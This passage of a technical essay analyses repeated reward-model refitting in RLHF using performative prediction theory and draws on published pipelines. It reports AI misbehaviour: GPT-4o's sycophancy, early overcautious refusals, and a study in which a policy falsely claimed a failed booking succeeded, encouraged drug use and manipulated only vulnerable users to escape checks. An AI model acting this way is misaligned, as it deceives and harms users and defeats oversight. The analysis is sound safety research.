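Developers who have described their pipelines mostly pool old comparisons with new ones, the option that did best in the simulations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic refitted its reward model and retrained its policy about once a week. Meta ran more rounds for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

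| Pipeline | Pace | Data for the reward model | Data for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | roughly weekly for about five weeks | all rounds | prompts from the comparisons, plus generated prompts |
| *Llama 2* | 14 weekly batches of comparisons, five successive policies | all rounds, plus public data | best responses from the last policy, later from all policies |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | six rounds | all rounds | latest comparisons only, for DPO |
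| Nie and colleagues | 15 versions in about 15 months | all rounds | recent user conversations, plus fixed data sets |

The KL coefficients that developers published were small. Anthropic used 0.001, and Meta used 0.005 or 0.01 for Llama 2. At 0.005, the earlier convergence guarantee for a linear reward model would require a penalty of $m > 800$, so it is of little use for analysing these loops.

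### Accuracy on newer responses

Anthropic's final reward model predicted people's choices in 74% of test comparisons of the original model's responses. Its accuracy was 70% for responses chosen as the best of several samples and 67% for responses from RLHF-trained policies. The reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, but with fewer comparisons from the RLHF-trained policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart.

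The ratings reported in *Llama 2* support that explanation. As the policy improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as nearly equal. The helpfulness reward model matched their choice on 80.7% of pairs in which one response was "significantly better", and on 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7% of pairs in the three categories of weaker preference. If the four categories were equally common, its overall accuracy would be 66%. If their shares shifted to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from strongest preference to weakest, the same reward model would score 62%. Falling accuracy on new data therefore doesn't prove that a reward model has become worse.

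A reward model can also go out of date. Meta collected comparisons from the latest Llama 2 policy before each new round because it expected the reward model's accuracy to drop quickly otherwise. Nie and colleagues measured such a drop by testing four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024, in which annotators judged the last response in a finished conversation.

| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
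|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did much worse on the next batch than on those it had trained on. When annotators chatted with the character themselves, accuracy on the next batch was 50% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Pooling seems to have prevented forgetting, since later models did as well on old batches as earlier ones had.

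It is harder to say how much of the drop came from changes in the policy. A steadily changing policy should have made the September model gradually less accurate, but it did no worse on the December batch than on the October one. However, its accuracy was near 50%, which left little room for a further fall. If the test pairs weren't kept out of training, memorisation could also explain why accuracy was high on familiar batches and low on new ones.

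Noisy labels make these figures even harder to interpret, because testing only on single labels can hide an improvement. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training a reward model left its agreement with a randomly chosen annotator between 59% and 60%, but raised its accuracy on pairs where all three annotators agreed from 67% to 71%.

For Llama 3, Meta kept only pairs in which annotators rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other. This removes uncertain labels but can exaggerate reward gaps. Suppose 30% of annotators find A clearly better and 40% find it slightly better, while 25% slightly prefer B and 5% clearly prefer it. A wins 70% of all comparisons but 86% of those that remain after filtering, so the fitted reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.79. For this pair, the increase affects the policy about as much as halving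 β would.

### Whether newer data produce better policies

Bai and colleagues fitted two reward models to about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only the original model's responses, while the second drew equally from the original model, best-of-several sampling and RLHF-trained policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model. Since both datasets were the same size, the advantage didn't come from having more comparisons.

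This comparison is close to the one missing from Wolf and colleagues' simulations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. A third of the mixed data came from best-of-several sampling, which needs a reward model but no RLHF-trained policy. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that the workers' quality improved, so the later labels may have been better.

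Nie and colleagues tested fresh prompts rather than fresh comparisons. They trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest deployed model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a test with real users, training on the more recent conversations raised engagement per active user by 10.6% and the breadth of engagement by 1.6%.

In a chat product, the prompt includes the policy's own earlier replies, so the deployed policy affects both the prompts and the responses in the next round. This can preserve habits that the reward model doesn't favour. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, the policy's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns. Refitting the reward model wouldn't correct that, so they also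 cleaned up the conversations used as prompts.

### Lost abilities and recurring overoptimisation

The third version of Llama 2 was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, even though its reward model was still trained on all the old comparisons. Meta had trained each of the first few policies on the highest-scoring responses from the version before. Meta says it fixed the problem by adding the best responses from all earlier versions, but the *Llama 2* paper gives no figures. The previous policy's weights can't explain the loss, because each version started again from the base model, but restarting doesn't protect an ability if the new training data come only from a policy that is losing it.

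At Anthropic, early policies responded to almost any sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. When Anthropic collected data on harmful requests, crowdworkers picked the *more harmful* of two responses, and the conversation continued from that one. Later turns therefore rarely included a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. This left the reward model with too few examples of such replies, and a simple refusal was enough for a high score.

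The weekly rounds collected comparisons only for helpfulness, so they didn't fill this gap. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests. They also worried that RLHF would make responses less varied, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

Many rounds of refitting didn't end overoptimisation at Meta either. The reward model scored the twelfth version of the character model higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user conversations, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In a seven-day test with users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the breadth of engagement hardly changed. The policy had also started using many more emojis. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the reward model and now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

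Engagement improved again in the next three versions, after the developers noticed the problem, changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of data, and optimised less aggressively. So the recovery doesn't show that refitting alone would have fixed the problem, although Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting.

Meta had looked for a similar divergence in Llama 2 by scoring responses with a second reward model trained on public data. It found none and suggested that repeated updates might be helping to prevent it. However, Llama 2's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 judged the responses than when Meta's own reward models did.

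### Faster updates

Moonshot AI's July 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes a critic, a model that judges responses, being updated during reinforcement learning. The critic learns from the policy's own outputs on tasks whose answers a program can check. Unlike the self-labelling methods described earlier, this gives the critic information that doesn't depend on its own judgement. Whether it also improves the critic's judgement of essays or advice is harder to establish, because no program can check those.

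Meta replaced the reward model for its character model less often, with 25 to 41 days between the four reward models in the table above. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes repeated updates to reward models as normal in production, but this general description doesn't show how often the developers of today's leading models refit theirs.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes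 that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weight given to user ratings can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 higher. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the policy gives the honest answer 78% of the time if user ratings make up 35% of the reward, but only 22% of the time if they make up 45%. Estimating either signal more precisely wouldn't help, because the problem comes from the ratings' preference for flattery and the weight they are given.

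OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

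The episode is good evidence that a flawed reward signal can get past a large developer's checks, but much weaker evidence about retraining loops. The ratings came from people using ChatGPT, so an earlier policy had influenced the data. But OpenAI describes one update with a new signal, not a reward model that drifted over several rounds of refitting. OpenAI ended the problem by restoring an old model, so nobody learned whether another refit would have corrected it. Since the trial users liked the sycophantic version, fresh ratings of its responses might have reinforced the problem.

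Nie and colleagues found similar biases in models that predict user reactions. Users often gave no thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question but gave one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. More ratings of the same kind would repeat these biases. The team therefore used the models' predictions only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

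### Gaps in the published evidence

Developers usually change several things between rounds. For Llama 2, Meta asked annotators for harder prompts, brought in more annotators and added PPO for the last version. The character model gained image generation, which alone raised the breadth of engagement by 1.7% when Meta introduced it. Tests that compare two complete versions can't separate these changes from the effect of refitting the reward model.

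Developers also choose what to publish. They may be more willing to describe a failure once they have fixed it, so the published cases probably make recovery look more common than it is.

None of these accounts includes the reward model's parameters or training losses from round to round. The accuracy table from Nie and colleagues comes closest, but accuracy doesn't show how much the scores changed. Developers who have kept their old reward models could publish results from the test described earlier, which compares scores from consecutive rounds. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether any production reward model has settled, oscillated or drifted.

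## Where the performative prediction model does not fit RLHF

RLHF pipelines differ from the theory of performative prediction in ways that better production records wouldn't fix. Some of these differences make the theory's predictions about RLHF too pessimistic, while others make them too optimistic or prevent the theory from supporting any conclusion.

| Assumption | What happens in RLHF | Effect on the theory |
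|---|---|---|
| The modeller can't control how the data respond | The developer trains the policy that supplies the responses | Too pessimistic |
| The data come from people with their own interests | The policy is a product of training | Too pessimistic |
| One parameter setting fits best | Many settings give the same scores | No conclusion about parameters, even if the loop settles |
| Retraining can go on indefinitely | Developers run a handful of rounds | Little guidance about early rounds |
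| People judge a given pair the same way in every round | Their judgements can change | Too optimistic |
| Only the deployed model changes the data | Annotators, guidelines and events also change them | Too optimistic |

Performative prediction doesn't require people's judgements to stay fixed. The assumption that they do was added when the framework was applied to RLHF, and it led to the result that a well-specified reward model needs only one refit.

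### The developer controls how the data respond

Kehrenberg and colleagues classify performative problems by how much the modeller knows about the distribution map. At one extreme, the modeller has to deploy a model and collect a limited number of real samples. At the other, they have a formula for the probability of every data point.

In RLHF, the policy assigns a known probability to every response, and the developer can sample as many responses as they like. Human labels are expensive, but sampling doesn't require them, so the developer can inspect the next round's responses before paying for any labels. In the apology example at β = 0.1, sampling 1,000 pairs would have shown that almost all contained the same answer twice. The developer could then have raised β and trained again.

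Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of real models, partly because this could be costly or unethical. For example, a bank that tries out a bad credit model harms its applicants, whereas an RLHF developer can train a policy against a bad reward model and never release it.

The developer also controls how strongly the data respond. In strategic classification, a person with features $x_0$ changes them to the $x$ that maximises

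$$u(x,\phi) - c(x,x_0)$$

which is the benefit of the new features minus the cost of changing them. The KL-penalised objective has a similar form, with the score as the benefit and the KL penalty as the cost. But applicants' circumstances determine their costs, whereas the developer chooses β, the length of training and the starting point.

Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as "simulating" performative prediction, and suggest that developers could adjust the loop to bring it closer to the theorem's conditions. A loop that violates those conditions may therefore only need different settings. But the earlier guarantees require a β so high that training hardly changes the policy.

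Strategic classification is also too pessimistic for RLHF because its standard version assumes that changing the features leaves the true label unchanged. For example, a loan applicant who improves their features is no more likely to repay the loan. In RLHF, people judge the new response itself, and a policy can raise its score by giving a better answer.

Loan applicants could also try to influence the bank's next model. But standard policy training doesn't reward a policy for influencing the next reward model, because the gradient omits the policy's effect on that model. Overoptimisation can still happen, since it only requires training the policy to score higher under the current reward model.

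### Different parameters, same scores

The convergence theorem is about the reward model's parameters, but the data don't determine those parameters uniquely. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities. In a neural network, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the output. The credit-scoring network of Mofakhami and colleagues has six hidden units, which can be ordered in 720 ways without changing its output.

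This rules out strong convexity. If an $m$-strongly convex loss had two different minimisers $a$ and $b$, the loss at their midpoint would be at least $\tfrac{m}{8}\|a-b\|^2$ below the minimum, which is impossible.

Comparing reward models' parameters is also a poor way to tell whether the retraining loop has settled. Wolf and colleagues gave each new reward model a randomly initialised final layer, so its parameters could differ from the previous model's even if its scores were the same.

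Mofakhami and colleagues compare models by their predictions instead. For Bradley-Terry, we can treat the score gap between two responses as the prediction, which removes the free constants. If all gaps lie between $-B$ and $B$, the loss gradient has size at most $M=\sigma(B)$ and the curvature is at least $m=\sigma(B)(1-\sigma(B))$. Their convergence condition for a convex model class then becomes

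$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,(1+e^B) < 1$$

For the exact KL-penalised policy, the sensitivity ε is at least $1/\beta^2$, because a small change in the gaps near the reference policy produces a χ² divergence of about $1/\beta^2$ times the average squared change. Since $C$ is at least 1, the condition can only hold if $\beta > 1+e^B$. With gaps of at most 1, β would have to exceed 3.7, and training could multiply a response's reference probability by at most about 1.3.

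So a fixed point in predictions makes sense for RLHF, but the guarantee is again too weak to be useful.

The comparisons also don't determine scores for responses that don't appear in them. Refitting the reward model therefore doesn't determine a unique next policy, whether we compare parameters or predictions.

A fixed point in policies is less sensitive to differences between reward models that barely change the outputs. Suppose a good response scores 0 under two reward models, a bad one scores −5 under the first and −10 under the second, and the reference policy gives both responses equally often. At β = 0.5, the trained policy gives the bad response about once in 22,000 samples under the first model and once in 485 million under the second, a difference users would hardly notice. The earlier condition $\beta>\varepsilon_r/2$ guarantees that the policy converges in this sense, as long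 as each refit determines the score gaps and training reaches the exact optimum. Real training varies with the random seed, so at best we can expect the policies to settle into a narrow range.

### A handful of rounds

Whether a loop eventually converges may matter little to a developer who runs it four times. If each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by 0.9, the loop converges, but 66% of the original distance remains after four rounds. With a factor of 1.1, the loop diverges, but the distance grows by only 46%. With a factor of 2, the distance grows sixteenfold, which the developer would probably notice.

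The theorem's bound applies to each round, so it could still help a developer who knew the factor. The size of the factor matters more than the usual question of whether it is below 1.

Developers can also keep the best policy from a run or go back to an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A loop that would eventually diverge can therefore still produce a good policy, so the theory understates how well such loops can do. The theory also gives no reason to expect the fourth policy from a convergent loop to be good.

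### When the model changes what people prefer

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts covariate shift, the case described earlier, with concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, a prediction that a patient will be readmitted to hospital may lead to care that prevents the readmission.

RLHF would involve concept shift if using a chatbot changed which of two given answers people preferred. The model of Wei and colleagues described earlier, in which a generator trains on outputs that users choose, allows for such changes by representing users' preferences in each round $t$ with a vector $w_t$. An output $x$ with features $h(x)$ has reward $r_t(x) = w_t\cdot h(x)$, where both vectors have length at most 1. Users see several outputs and choose output $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$, so a larger $\tau$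 makes them more likely to choose the output with the highest reward.

Let $s$ be the share of training data that comes from users' choices. The rest comes from a fixed reference distribution. When users choose from many outputs at once, the updates are

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + s\,\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tau r_t}]}$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,w_t + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[h(x)]$$

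In each round, preferences move a fraction ρ of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

Suppose two outputs have unrelated features and users initially have no preference between them. The model starts by giving the first output 60% of the time and trains only on users' choices. With τ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, this share is still 60% after one round, then rises to 71%, 90% and 99% over the next three. If preferences were fixed, it would stay at 60%. Users come to prefer the first output only because they saw it more often.

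Wei and colleagues call this lock-in and prove that it can happen with any output. Their proof assumes that the process starts close to the final state, in which the model gives only one output and users' preferences match it. In the two-output example, the proof applies only if the winning output already makes up more than 87.5% of what the model produces, but lock-in can begin much further from the final state.

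Enough reference data still prevents lock-in when preferences change, but the condition in the proof becomes stricter:

$$s\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \quad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

The constants $L_p$ and $L_w$ bound how strongly the chosen outputs depend on the current model and on current preferences. At τ = 1, the condition limits users' choices to 0.28% of the training data, compared with 0.7% if preferences are fixed. At τ = 5, the limit is less than one example in 10 billion, which is far stricter than necessary in the two-output case. In that case, if the reference data is evenly split and τ = 5, the model returns to an even split from any starting point when $s$ is below 2/7.

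Wei and colleagues also ran 20 rounds with an image generator and simulated users, at τ = 5 and ρ = 0.01. In each round, the users chose 5,000 of 10,000 images from ten classes. When the generator trained only on chosen images and users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When users initially preferred cats, the generator shifted towards cats. When 90% of the training images came from the original data, the classes' shares stayed close to equal in both cases.

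These runs are a weak test of changing preferences because the users already strongly preferred the class that won, so fixed preferences would also have led to lock-in. At ρ = 0.01, the initial preference vector keeps about 82% of its weight after 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues report that changing ρ mainly affected how fast preferences moved, and that lock-in still occurred.

A further experiment showed that the mix of classes in the reference data matters as well as the amount. The aim was to keep each of four classes above 8% of outputs, and the costs of collecting images were invented. Reference data with equal amounts of every class did not achieve this when it made up half of the training set, at a cost of 41,000. A mixture chosen to meet the aim succeeded when it made up only a third of the training set, at a cost of about 44,000.

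An accurate reward model doesn't prevent lock-in. Suppose people are initially indifferent between answers A and B, but seeing one more often makes them like it more. Let A's true reward exceed B's by 0.5 times A's share of the policy's outputs minus B's share. Each round, the developer learns the current rewards exactly and trains a new policy from a uniform reference with β = 0.1. If A starts slightly ahead, the policy ends up giving it 99.3% of the time, and people prefer it 62% of the time. If B starts ahead, the result is reversed. The policy also no longer stops changing after a single refit. Small leads fade only if β is above 0.25.

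Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. The research doesn't show that annotators' comparisons change in the same way. Developers could test that by asking annotators to judge the same fixed pairs in every round. Including annotators who hadn't used the model would help separate its influence from that of outside events.

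### Feedback that rewards manipulation

User feedback can reward harmful behaviour even if the way people give it never changes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings of its latest conversations. Other language models played the users, and there was no separate reward model.

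In one task, the policy tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the policy admitted the error. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use when users rewarded this. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had gone through safety training.

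The policy still learned to manipulate users in the therapy task when only 2% of them rewarded manipulation. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to recognise such users and behaved normally with the rest. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. Adding safety data during training improved scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using language models to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

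These experiments show that a developer can collect fresh feedback from the latest policy and still reinforce bad behaviour, because the ratings measure immediate satisfaction. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have the same flaw. The experiments don't show preferences changing between rounds, since the simulated users followed the same rating rules throughout.

The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scenarios were unrealistic. The later GPT-4o episode is limited evidence of a similar effect in a deployed model.

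### Changes from outside the loop

New annotators, guidelines and topics can change the data whatever the developer does with the reward model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the theory to a mixture of data that respond to the model and data that don't. With $u_t$ for the outside share in round $t$,

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\phi) = (1-u_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\phi) + u_t P_t$$

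The outside distribution $P_t$ can change over time, so the stable point can move. They prove that one refit multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most

$$\frac{(1-u_t)\,\varepsilon L}{m}$$

If half the data come from sources other than the policy, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. But if the stable point keeps moving, the reward model may always lag behind it. For example, if each refit halves the model's distance to the stable point, which then moves by one unit, the model can remain up to two units away. The total excess loss is at most a constant times the sum of the initial distance and the total movement of the stable point.

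Developers can use this result by adding comparisons that don't depend on the latest policy. In the straight-line toy loop at β = 0.5, refitting on new data alone makes the slope diverge. If at least three-quarters of the pairs always come from the reference policy, the distance from the stable slope at least halves each round. With exactly three-quarters, the policy settles at a mean of 2.67, while the best response is 2. Without the reference-policy pairs, the stable point had a mean of 1.33, so adding them stabilises the loop but makes the policy overshoot the best response instead of falling short of it.

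The mixture doesn't cover every outside change. New guidelines can alter how annotators judge the policy's own responses, which changes $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ itself, the part that Lee and Zrnic keep fixed. A change can also be hard to classify as inside or outside, as when Meta changed its annotation guidelines after its character model began overusing emojis.

Another method seeks the performative optimum by trying small changes to the model. If the optimum doesn't move, the upper bound on the method's average excess loss after $T$ rounds shrinks as $d/\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of model parameters. Ignoring constants, a reward model with 70 million parameters would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ rounds to bring this bound below 1. The optimum is also a poor target for RLHF, since a reward model can lower its performative risk by making the policy worse.

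### The case for keeping the framework

Performative prediction is arguably unnecessary for analysing RLHF if the reward model is well-specified and people's judgements stay fixed. The loop is then a form of adaptive data collection, and the sample-complexity theorems describe it in more detail.

But those theorems assume a fixed target. When the reward model is misspecified, the best fit depends on which responses the policy gives. When people adapt to the model, the true reward can depend on the policy too. Collecting more data from the current policy doesn't remove either dependence, but performative prediction provides tools for analysing both.

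It also lets developers estimate how much one round of retraining amplifies a difference between reward models. A developer could take two slightly different reward models, train a policy against each, collect comparisons from both policies and refit. They would then divide the difference between the new reward models' scores by the difference between the old ones', measuring both as in the earlier test of consecutive rounds. Repeating the test with two identical reward models and different random seeds would show how much of the difference comes from noise.

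The result would apply only to the kind of difference the developer tested, because the loop might amplify other kinds more strongly. A ratio well above 1 would still be a reason to raise β or add outside comparisons before running another round. A bank can't easily run this test, since it has only one population of applicants, but an RLHF developer can train as many policies as their budget allows.
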